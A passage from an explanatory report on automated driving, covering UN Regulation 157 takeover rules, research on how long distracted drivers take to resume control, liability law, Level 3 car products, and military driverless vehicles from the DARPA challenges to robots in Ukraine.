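Uber also began putting two people in each car, with the one in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road and intervening. If that person looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. The camera system resembles Bainbridge's idea of an alarm that checks whether the operator is monitoring, but it detects only where a person is looking, and people can stare at a road without taking it in.

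Regulators responded unevenly. The crash strongly influenced Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, in which the state asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there did so, and by late 2019 all six were using two operators. The NTSB urged NHTSA to require a safety report from every company testing such cars and to evaluate the reports. At the time the reports were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California alone. By the end of 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules, so another company could still test there as Uber had.

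## Level 3 cars and the time a person needs to take over

A Level 3 car doesn't require the constant watching that failed in Tempe, but it has to alert its driver early enough for them to take over. How much time the driver needs depends heavily on what they were doing and what counts as being back in control.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The first international rules for Level 3 cars, UN Regulation 157, came into force on 22 January 2021. The official treaty record lists 57 parties to them (United Nations, 2020). The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without further input from the driver. At first it limited them to 60 km/h, a speed that on a motorway usually means a traffic jam. In June 2022 the World Forum adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022), and the amended text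 took effect in January 2023 (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023).

The system may drive only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. It can switch on only if the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and available to take over. The weather must also be suitable, the sensors must pass a self-check, and the data recorder must be working. If one of these conditions is no longer met, the system generally has to prompt the driver to take over.

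While the car drives itself, it also monitors the driver. It must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver immediately and, if the driver doesn't respond suitably, issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt also triggers a request. These checks can show that someone is awake and in the driver's seat, but a driver engrossed in a film could also pass them.

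For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system issues the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration and intensifies within four seconds. The system also stops any film playing on the car's own screens, but not on the driver's phone.

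The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, it begins an automatic stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres a second, so it covers 361 metres in ten seconds. The system should then aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which from that speed takes about nine seconds and

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres.

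If the driver never responds and the car holds its speed until the stop begins, the car will therefore come to rest about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request. It must stop in the least risky place it can reach. Above 60 km/h, the regulation permits only systems that can change lanes during the stop, so that they can try to reach the hard shoulder. Slower systems may stop in their lane. The ability to change lanes while stopping puts the faster cars close to the border between Level 3 and Level 4, which Bryant Walker Smith found hard to draw.

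It would be easy to read the ten seconds as a promise that no hazard will arrive sooner. The regulation promises only that the system will normally keep driving for that long, and the system must deal with emergencies itself. Suppose another car cuts in while travelling 30 km/h (8.33 metres a second) slower. If its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and it holds its speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds

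8.33 ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 ≈ 1.04 seconds.

No one reading a newspaper could take over in time to deal with that. The regulation assigns the fastest responses to the machine, as Bainbridge recommended, and leaves the driver the problems that can wait. This arrangement is weakest when the system or the vehicle has a severe fault. The car may then begin to stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet all the other requirements.

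### Taking control from a working system

The introduction to Regulation 157 states that the driver can override the system at any time, but under the detailed rules, turning the steering wheel overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration. The manufacturer must vary this threshold according to whether the driver seems attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors is enough to count as attentive.

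A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its control of speed. But if the driver's hands are off the wheel, the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request. The driver then briefly controls the speed while the system controls the direction, a split like the one at Nagoya, except that the driver gets a warning. The system switches off when a driver who is holding the wheel steers, brakes or accelerates firmly enough.

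The system may also weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. These exceptions protect a driver who wakes suddenly and jerks the wheel towards a lorry. However, they could work against a driver who swerves around debris that the sensors have missed, because the software would account only for the collision it predicts the swerve will cause.

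### Five seconds and seven seconds

Gold, Damböck and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich tested how much warning a fully distracted driver needs in *Take over!* (2013). They put 32 BMW employees in a moving driving simulator at a simulated 120 km/h and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. They told them that the system was flawless and needed no supervision unless it alerted them.

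After about a quarter of an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the participants had five seconds (167 metres) before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had seven seconds (233 metres). They could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group drove the same route by hand and met the same crash without an alarm.

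| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds reacted later than those given five, using roughly half of the two extra seconds to decide what to do and the other half for the manoeuvre. Even with seven seconds, people coming back from the screen braked or swerved with two to three times as much acceleration as the manual drivers. The difference in acceleration between the five- and seven-second groups was not statistically significant. Three people in the five-second group stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

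Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The experimenters had left the next lane empty, so this caused no collisions, but on a real motorway some of these drivers might have hit a car in the blind spot. Even an excellent reaction time, such as two seconds, would not show whether a driver had checked for other cars.

The groups were small, with 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones left after exclusions, and the participants were mostly young. Each participant faced the emergency without having seen a similar one earlier in the experiment, a strength that many later studies lack. The result suggests that seven seconds is too short for a calm manoeuvre around an obstacle, but it doesn't show that ten is enough.

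### From the steering wheel to the traffic

A takeover has several stages, and researchers have often used the same terms for different stages. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 100-article review first circulated in 2025, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) distinguish when a driver is physically ready from when the driver deliberately starts to drive. Being ready might mean having both hands on the wheel. Putting them there takes about the same time in most situations because it is largely a reflex. Researchers commonly count deliberate driving as starting when the driver steers more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 percent of its travel, a threshold taken from the Munich experiment.

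Even deliberate steering doesn't show that the driver understands the traffic. Someone who looks up from a film has to find out which lanes are free, how fast the nearby cars are moving and why the system is handing back control. Schwarz's conference paper on takeovers cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. Michael Nees also used the 40-second figure.

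Regulation 157 allows the handover much earlier than that. Once a request has begun, the system may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel and shows a single sign of attention, such as looking at the road ahead. A startled driver could do both in two or three seconds. The car would otherwise have kept driving for several more seconds, so a driver who responds quickly may be in more danger than one who responds slowly. The regulation includes quite detailed safeguards for drivers who don't respond, but much less protection for those who respond before they understand the situation.

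### Averages and slow drivers

Most early experiments presented drivers with an emergency, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied the more ordinary case in which there is none. On a simulated motorway, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, then resumed control when prompted. According to Claims Journal (2017), the prompts came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond.

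The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to respond, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 928 metres. Under Regulation 157, the car would have stopped itself before that driver responded, although a more insistent warning would probably have produced a faster response. Drivers who read a newspaper had longer and more varied response times than those who monitored the system. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, estimated that drivers typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer when they are under no time pressure.

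Part of this delay is sensible. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) distinguish how quickly drivers can take over from how quickly they see a reason to, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a statistical analysis of 129 studies. Drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. In one of the studies, participants who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds on average.

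By comparing conditions within the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues could also estimate what other changes do to the average:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Having had the eyes closed | 1.19 s longer |
| Taking over a second time | 1.00 s shorter |
| Hearing the request rather than only seeing it | 1.41 s shorter |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s shorter |

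The figures for closed eyes, sound and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters most for interpreting the rest of the research. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. An owner who is rarely asked to take over will be less practised than these volunteers. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by taking over promptly or becoming less absorbed in other activities.

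Safety margins also shouldn't be based on average takeover times, because some drivers respond much more slowly than average. Suppose 100,000 cars each issue one request a day. If one driver in a thousand fails to respond within ten seconds, 100 cars a day will begin an automatic stop on a motorway. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may depend on even rarer cases, beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. This fleet would have one such case a day on average. An experiment with 30 volunteers can't measure a case that rare, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a general time limit.

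Liang and colleagues found that researchers had recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds of warning. The average was nearly nine seconds, which left about 6 seconds after a typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. That is close to the ten seconds in the UN rules, but it is rather weak support for them, because the studies used different speeds and defined a good outcome differently, and most of the takeover times used in the calculation were averages.

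A longer warning doesn't solve the problem by itself, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and the sensors can't always detect a problem that far ahead. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a variable warning time, equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. This would suit a planned exit, where the car can choose when to ask. In a sudden emergency, the car may have no extra time to give a slow driver, even if it accurately predicts that they need it.

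### From the simulator to the road

Almost all these experiments took place in simulators, where nobody can be hurt. Liang and colleagues note that takeovers in real cars can look much faster. They cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.72 seconds across the studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed. But the real cars were test vehicles with trained drivers who, like Google's, were supposed to be watching the road, so the difference reflects the drivers' job more than the use of simulators.

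Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers in a Tesla on real roads and found that the spread of takeover times was strongly correlated between the two. This gives some support to simulator results for attentive drivers. It does not show how drivers reading a newspaper would behave, because the drivers on the road had to monitor the system.

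The experiment in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* came closer to Level 3. Twenty people drove through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a car that appeared to drive itself but whose automation was simulated, and they were free to do other things. Their takeovers became faster with experience, as in the simulators, which suggests that new owners need practice to use such a car well. None of this research shows how people respond to a real emergency after months of uneventful trips, which would be hard to test ethically.

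### Who is responsible

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in June 2017, four years before the UN rules took effect. The amended law treats the person who switches the system on as the driver, even while the system is steering. This kept a human driver in the car, as the Vienna Convention required. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to resume driving.

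The driver must take over without undue delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer working within its intended conditions. A burst tyre or other drivers sounding their horns might be obvious enough. Because the law doesn't let the driver rely entirely on the takeover request, someone wearing headphones or lying back with closed eyes runs a legal risk even if no alarm sounds.

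Before a takeover request, a driver who uses the system as intended has a good defence against a charge of careless driving, because the law allowed them to look away. After taking over, they are responsible as usual. Their responsibility in the seconds between is less clear. "Without undue delay" sets no fixed time, and the ten seconds in the UN regulation determine when the car may start to stop but don't give the driver a right to wait that long. A court would probably excuse a driver who needed three seconds to look up, but would less readily excuse one who finished a message, let the car stop in its lane and was then hit from behind.

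In Germany, injured people don't have to wait for fault to be settled, because the vehicle's registered keeper is liable for most injuries it causes, whoever was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from a manufacturer whose product was defective. The 2017 law doubled the limits on the keeper's liability for automated driving, to 10 million euros for deaths and injuries. To show who was driving, both German law and Regulation 157 require the car to record when control passed between the driver and the system and when the system prompted the driver to take over.

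In Britain, too, the insurer pays first if a vehicle listed as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. The approval authority keeps the list, which the Vehicle Certification Agency describes in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

### The cars that reached customers

Honda was the first manufacturer to offer a Level 3 car with official approval. In March 2021 it began leasing a version of its Legend saloon in Japan, limited to 100 cars. The system could activate in expressway congestion at speeds up to about 30 km/h and keep operating up to 50 km/h.

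Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 for its S-Class and EQS saloons. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and a version for up to 40 mph followed in Nevada and California. German regulators later approved a version for up to 95 km/h, which had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. BMW began offering a 60 km/h system in its 7 Series in 2024. Both companies' systems were still limited to speeds well below the 130 km/h that UN rules had allowed since January 2023.

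Manufacturers then began to drop Level 3 systems. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its own 60 km/h system was ready, but did not put it on sale. In August, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the programme because of its cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. Stellantis itself cited limited demand. In early 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, reportedly because it was expensive and few customers wanted it. BMW reportedly made a similar decision for the revised 7 Series.

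A car that may have nobody watching the road for ten seconds needs backup brakes, backup steering and more sensors, and the early products let their owners do little more than watch a film in a traffic jam. Their withdrawal doesn't mean that drivers had proved too slow to take over. Other companies still saw a future for Level 3. In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models for limited use, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand at up to 80 km/h. General Motors has promised a car for 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

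Mercedes-Benz and BMW meanwhile put more effort into Level 2 systems that do more of the driving on more kinds of road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the international rules for these systems. It leaves responsibility with the driver at all times, which makes the systems cheaper to build and easier to defend in court. But it also means the driver must supervise the car while it drives, which Uber's operator failed to do. The regulation acknowledges the risk of complacency and requires the car to monitor the driver's hands or eyes.

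## Military ground vehicles

A Level 3 car keeps a person in the driver's seat because the person may have to take over. Armies have a reason to remove the driver even if the machine drives worse than a soldier, because an enemy may kill the driver. Planners therefore expected armed forces to be early users of driverless vehicles. Armies did adopt unmanned ground vehicles, but soldiers drive most of them by remote control, and military trucks that drive themselves have been in trials for about two decades.

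"Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. An unmanned vehicle may be autonomous, meaning it drives itself, or a soldier may steer it remotely. Control of the driving is also separate from the decision to fire a weapon mounted on the vehicle. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It doesn't apply to unarmed supply trucks, even autonomous ones.

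### Why armies seemed likely to go first

The case for driverless military vehicles was strongest for supply convoys. Most of their trucks had little armour, and roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan killed and injured many of the soldiers and civilians who drove and guarded them. According to the article *Automating Army Convoys* (not the study of the same name discussed below), these losses gave the US Army the idea of running convoys with fewer people. The Army had been interested in robots before then. *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), by a National Research Council committee of outside experts, ranked fewer casualties as the most important benefit of unmanned vehicles, ahead of their suitability for dull and repetitive work.

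A commander can also take risks with a machine that would be unacceptable with a crew. QinetiQ, a company that makes military robots, argues that robots can meet a threat before people or expensive crewed vehicles do. This is convincing for a small scouting robot but less so for a truck full of ammunition, because a unit at the front is waiting for the load, and soldiers may have to go out and recover the truck if it gets stuck. A commander can accept risk only on behalf of his own side, and deployed trucks share roads with civilians who, like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, have not agreed to the experiment.

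Armed forces had public research money and were exempt from some civilian rules. Dickmanns's van reached German roads in 1992 with a military number plate. In the United States, the federal safety standards do not apply to vehicles built for the armed forces and sold directly to them, so the Army could have ordered a truck without a brake pedal, a requirement NHTSA could not waive for Google. NHTSA's rules were never the hardest part of Google's problem, however. An exemption lets an army use a driverless truck sooner, but it does not make the truck better at recognising pedestrians.

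A wartime supply route has hardly any of the six features that favour leaving the driver out. Strangers use it, nobody fully controls it, the trucks are heavy, and stopping may be the most dangerous thing they can do. An enemy can also study how the trucks behave and exploit this. For example, a truck that reliably stops for anyone standing in the road would be very easy to ambush, even though the same behaviour is safe in a peacetime town.

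### One third by 2015

In the defence authorisation act for 2001, the U.S. Congress set a goal that one third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Section 220 of the act set a similar goal for long-range strike aircraft by 2010 and reserved $100 million for joint programmes between the services and DARPA, the military's research agency.

The goal was narrower than it sounds. It asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", and the section defined unmanned vehicles to include autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled systems. A fleet in which soldiers steered every vehicle from a distance would therefore have met the goal. The section also defined "operational ground combat vehicles" as those the Army acquired through one programme, the Future Combat System, which was to equip its future force. Existing tanks and supply trucks did not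 count.

Later accounts tended to leave out both limits. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004), a news report on the first DARPA race, described the goal as one third of all the department's ground vehicles. People still often wrongly cite Section 220 as a deadline for self-driving military vehicles.

By 2015 there were no vehicles to count towards the goal, because the Defense Department had cancelled the Future Combat Systems vehicles in 2009, before any reached a combat unit. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, objected that the design of the crewed vehicles took too little account of what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. They were light and relied more on good information than on armour. Roadside bombs, which had strengthened the case for driverless trucks, therefore also helped end the programme on which the goal depended.

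The Army also missed the goal under a looser reading. It had bought thousands of small remote-controlled robots, which soldiers used to inspect and disarm bombs, but its tanks and infantry carriers still had crews. Missing the goal is weak evidence about whether self-driving was feasible, because Congress had not asked for self-driving. Remote control would have been enough, and the Army did not add that to its combat vehicles either.

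### Four classes of vehicle

The National Research Council's committee sorted the vehicles the Army might want by how much guidance they would need, and gave an example of each class.

| Class | Who finds the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated | A soldier drives from a distance | A small robot that searches buildings and tunnels |
| Semi-autonomous follower or "preceder" | The vehicle follows a soldier or another vehicle, or travels ahead of them with some help | A carrier for supplies |
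| Platform-centric autonomous | The vehicle carries out an assigned mission with little further guidance | A "wingman" for a crewed combat vehicle |
| Network-centric autonomous | The vehicle does the same as part of a network of machines and sensors | A team that finds and attacks targets |

Unlike SAE's levels, these classes don't specify who acts when the system cannot, so a "wingman" might stop, call for help or keep driving badly when it fails. The last class also combines navigation with the decision to shoot. These are better kept separate, since a machine could be excellent at navigation and still leave every decision to shoot to a person.

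The committee expected the simpler classes to be ready first. Teleoperation already worked, and the National Research Council noted that the Army had adapted commercial remote-controlled vehicles to clear mines and scout in towns. Autonomy was much further off. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, wrote in an article on the report that autonomous ground vehicles were beyond existing technology and that nobody had yet combined the separate advances into a working system.

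Perception was the main difficulty. A car on a motorway can look for painted lines on a flat surface, whereas a vehicle crossing open country has to tell grass it can drive over from grass that hides a rock or a ditch. The National Research Council made perception the top priority, both for getting from one place to another and for understanding what is happening nearby. Different organisations were developing the parts in separate programmes, and the committee found no way to tell how much performance was being lost when the parts were combined.

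### Two races across the desert

DARPA decided that a prize would be the quickest and cheapest way to bring in new people. Existing research vehicles crossed difficult ground very slowly, but DARPA wanted an average of at least 15 to 20 mph, according to its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004). The agency offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in under ten hours with nobody on board.

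Fifteen teams qualified for the race on 13 March 2004, and two withdrew before the start. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went furthest, covering 7.4 miles, about 5 percent of the course, before it left the track on a mountain bend and got caught on a bank of earth. Another vehicle turned over at its first right-angled corner. One stopped halfway up a hill with its engine running because the software did not give it enough throttle. TerraMax, a very large truck made by Oshkosh, kept mistaking bushes for obstacles and reversing away from them, and was stuck after 1.2 miles.

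A human driver would have handled most of these problems without thinking. But the failures damaged only vehicles and fences, so DARPA could let them happen, whereas any safety driver on a public road would have intervened.

It ran a second race on 8 October 2005, with a $2 million prize and a 132-mile course near Primm. There were 195 applicants. After videos, visits and qualifying runs, 23 vehicles started, and DARPA (2006) recorded five finishers:

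| Vehicle | Team | Average speed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | Stanford University | 19.1 mph | 6 h 53 min |
| Sandstorm | Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.6 mph | 7 h 5 min |
| H1ghlander | Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.2 mph | 7 h 15 min |
| Kat-5 | Gray Team | 17.5 mph | 7 h 30 min |
| TerraMax | Oshkosh | 10.2 mph | 12 h 55 min |

Only the first four vehicles met the ten-hour limit. DARPA did not want the people following TerraMax to drive in the dark, so it spent the night in the desert with its engine running and finished the next day. DARPA described this as more than 24 hours of autonomous operation without human intervention, apart from stop and restart commands and the addition of five gallons of diesel.

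The vehicles improved greatly in 19 months, and all but one beat the best distance of 2004. DARPA called the result conclusive proof that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. Five vehicles finished, which proves that it was possible but not that an army could have relied on it. The median vehicle covered only 26 miles, and a supply unit needs nearly all its trucks to arrive.

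The course was also easier to navigate than unmapped ground. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team the route, with set speeds of 10 to 40 mph depending on the section. The vehicles had to stay on the route and avoid obstacles, including more than 50 utility poles, but they did not have to work out whether a valley had a way through. No one tried to mislead their sensors or block the road.

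### What replaced the driver on board

DARPA issued every team with a radio emergency stop, which could halt the vehicle and restart it from a safe distance. A crewed control vehicle with a transmitter followed each robot, and the command centre tracked them all. Either the crew or the command centre could stop a robot that seemed to be heading into danger.

The switch could stop a vehicle but not steer it. This was acceptable because DARPA had made stopping safe by closing the route, starting the vehicles five minutes apart and keeping the public away. A robot that stopped in the wrong place would only lose the race or have to wait. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that pauses ordered by officials didn't count against a team's time, though working out the deductions delayed the result.

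Even in these conditions, stopping a vehicle could do harm. In 2004, officials paused one of the leading vehicles at mile six to let a recovery truck pass. When they released it, a football-sized rock kept it from moving and ended its race.

The arrangement also needed a lot of people. For the 2005 race, DARPA leased 30 pickup trucks as control vehicles, more than there were robots on the course. It put up communications equipment at four hilltop sites and used over 200 staff in the last two weeks, or about nine for every vehicle that started. Some of them handled the press or watched for environmental damage, but many were doing, from outside the robots, work that a driver does alone, such as looking ahead, keeping a safe distance and deciding when to stop.

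### Traffic on a closed air base

DARPA added traffic to its third contest, the Urban Challenge, held on 3 November 2007 on the streets of the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Vehicles had to merge, park, pass, and take their turn at junctions. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, by Leonard, How and colleagues, describes the task as 60 miles in three missions, with a six-hour limit. Officials gave time penalties for dangerous or mistaken behaviour. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), the 150 judges used the California Driver Handbook.

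Eighty-nine teams applied, 11 reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won with a car called Boss, ahead of Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin. DARPA has published two conflicting accounts of the finish. According to the DARPA page from the time, Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 pm, and Boss followed a minute later. According to a later DARPA history, Boss crossed at 1:43 pm and Junior 19 minutes later. The earlier account is probably right about the order in which they crossed the line. The cars started one at a time, so Boss could finish second and still have the shorter run, and the 19 minutes may be the difference between the two runs.

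Professional drivers drove the other traffic, 30 Ford saloons that DARPA had equipped with safety cages, racing seats and radios. More than four miles of barriers lined the qualifying courses. In eight days of qualifying, the robots hit only one traffic car. During the final, Cornell's and MIT's vehicles bumped at low speed, and officials stopped TerraMax just before it drove into a building. A chase vehicle followed each finalist and could stop it in an emergency, and the command centre could stop every robot on the course at once.

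The Urban Challenge was much closer to civilian driving than the desert had been, but DARPA had removed the people who make public roads difficult. There were no pedestrians, and everyone on the course had agreed to be there, knew that another car might be a robot, and had protection if it drove dangerously. Bystanders in a real town have none of these advantages, whether the vehicle belongs to an army or a taxi company.

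The builders also kept a human override. MIT fitted its Land Rover with computer controls designed for disabled drivers, partly because they were a proven way to switch between a human driver and the computer. This let its engineers ride in the car during development and take over when needed. They left the driver's seat empty only for the contest, where barriers and a radio switch replaced the person who could take over.

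Military funding produced results for civilians sooner than for soldiers. One team built a rotating laser sensor for the 2005 race, which led to a commercial product with 64 lasers. That product took about a million distance measurements a second and became central to MIT's car in 2007. Chris Urmson, Carnegie Mellon's technology director in 2007, joined Google's project in 2009. DARPA succeeded in its aim of enlarging the field, but most of the new researchers had no particular reason to build army trucks.

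### Three ways to crew a convoy

In January 2006 Oshkosh demonstrated technology from TerraMax on the Palletized Load System, an Army supply truck that carries 16.5 tons. A convoy seemed a good place to start because only the first truck has to find the way. The others can follow the path it has just shown to be passable.

The path may not stay clear, however. Suppose nine trucks follow a leader at 50-metre intervals and 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second. The last truck reaches any given point

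(9 × 50) ÷ 11.1 ≈ 40 seconds

after the first, which is plenty of time for a child or a goat to walk into the road. Every follower therefore still has to watch for obstacles.

*Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (RAND, 2020) summarises a study by Shawn McKay and colleagues at RAND's Army-sponsored centre. They compared three arrangements with current practice, in which two soldiers ride in each cab.

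| Arrangement | Who is on board | Reduction in soldiers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crew in the lead truck and one soldier in each follower | 28 percent |
| Partially unmanned | A crew in the lead truck and nobody in the followers | 37 percent |
| Fully automated | Nobody in any of the trucks | 78 percent |

The small gap between the first two figures is surprising. If removing one soldier from each follower cuts the number at risk by 28 percent, removing both from the same trucks should cut it by 56 percent. The partially unmanned convoy must keep more crewed trucks than its short description implies, or need extra soldiers elsewhere. One likely reason is that a lead crew can look after only a limited number of empty trucks, so a long convoy would need several crewed lead trucks.

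RAND recommended the minimally manned convoy as a bridge to the partially unmanned one. It would deliver about three quarters of the reduction, and its technology was ready for towns and highways. The summary in McKay (2020) gives 2019 as the earliest date empty followers might be ready for highway driving. By the time RAND published the study in February 2020, it expected this to take several more years, and full automation much longer. Most automated driving systems had been tested on roads with clear markings and standard signs, but an army might encounter broken surfaces, open country and herds of animals while under attack.

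Each follower truck carries a soldier mainly because a halt is dangerous. In the DARPA races, a robot that met something it couldn't interpret could stop and wait. If a truck in the middle of a convoy does this, those behind it may have to stop too, which makes the whole column a target. A soldier on board can drive round the obstacle in seconds. Without one, a crew from another truck would have to walk to the stopped vehicle, exposed to the dangers that led the Army to automate the convoy.

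A radio stop has a further weakness in war, because an enemy can jam the signal. This was not a problem in the Mojave, where nobody wanted to interfere. Engineers have to decide what a military truck does when it loses the signal. If it halts, an enemy can stop the convoy by jamming, but if it keeps going, nobody can halt a jammed truck that has gone wrong.

But the bridge depends on a person watching a machine that seldom fails, a job that Uber's operator did badly. It also removes the second person from the vehicle, as Uber did in 2017. Convoy drives are long and monotonous, and a soldier alone at night has nobody to keep them awake. Vehicles following 50 metres apart at 40 km/h are separated by 4.5 seconds. That is far longer than the quarter of a second in the automated platoons at San Diego and gives an attentive driver time to react, but it is shorter than the 5 to 15 seconds of warning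 that researchers recommend for distracted drivers.

McKay, a RAND researcher, calls the design of the human role the major technical drawback of the minimally manned convoy. The truck would have to show the soldier what its sensors detect, give warnings through more than one sense, and make its intentions clear to people outside. The remaining soldiers would also have more to think about. RAND expected the Army to need fewer beginners and more senior drivers, much as Bainbridge had predicted for automated plants.

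"Soldiers at risk" is a rough measure, too. It counts everyone exposed as equal, although a soldier alone in a cab may be worse off than one of a pair, because nobody else can drive if that soldier is wounded. If automation made a convoy stop more often, the remaining soldiers would also be exposed for longer. The 28 percent is therefore a reduction in the number of people on the road, and casualties might fall by more or less than that.

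The Army had meanwhile been testing a more ambitious arrangement, described in U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC*, in which automated trucks follow a lead vehicle with a two-soldier crew. Freedberg reported for the news site Breaking Defense that the 2020 version allowed up to nine followers, and two suppliers told him they could remove the crew from the lead vehicle as well. Their confidence may have been justified on a test route, but they were also selling the equipment. Forterra, which makes such systems, states in *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* that one transport company had 60 trucks fitted with the automation and had trained its own instructors. The trial was substantial but fell far short of changing how the Army moves supplies.

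### What armies use now

Progress since then has been slow, and better software would remove only some of the obstacles to military ground autonomy. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, groups them under technology, tactics, purchasing and bureaucracy, incompatible systems, cyberattack and electronic warfare, and military culture.

American programmes have had mixed results. In 2025 the Army dropped its Robotic Combat Vehicle, a light unmanned vehicle meant to travel ahead of crewed ones, but kept paying companies to fit self-driving equipment to small troop carriers. The Marine Corps began fielding an anti-ship missile launcher on an unmanned truck in 2024. Marines can drive the truck by remote control or have it follow another vehicle, and they decide separately when to fire. In 2025 the Corps cancelled a related launcher for the larger Tomahawk missile because the vehicle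 did not suit the coastal terrain it was meant for.

Ground robots came into much wider use in the war in Ukraine. Both sides use small ones to carry supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded, and some carry weapons. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an attack near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones. Ukraine ordered robots by the thousand in 2025. Its published totals do not separate those that navigate by themselves from those that people drive, but accounts from the front up to 2025 describe nearly all of them as driven remotely by a soldier watching video. A few could follow a preset route or retrace their path if they lost contact.

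These robots fit the argument about equipment and risk much better than supply trucks do. They are small, slow and fairly cheap, and a commander can lose several without losing a battle. They mostly operate close to the front, where few civilians remain. The soldier who drives one also handles perception, which the National Research Council's committee found so hard to automate.

The weak point of military ground robots is their communications link. In its *RAS Strategy*, a plan for robotic and autonomous systems, the U.S. Army expected communications in dense cities to be "stretched to the breaking point". In Ukraine, jamming also disrupts communications in open fields. Crews respond with satellite links, relays and fibre-optic cable that the robot unwinds behind it, but each has limits. The cable, for example, can snag or break.

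Jamming gives armies a stronger reason to want autonomy than civilian operators have. A driverless taxi that loses its connection can pull over and wait, but a military robot that stops under fire will probably be destroyed, along with any wounded soldier it is carrying. Even the ability to drive the last kilometre alone would be valuable. The robot would only have to do better than one that has lost its remote driver, which is a lower standard than matching a careful human driver on a public road.

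## Driverless vehicles in factories and mines

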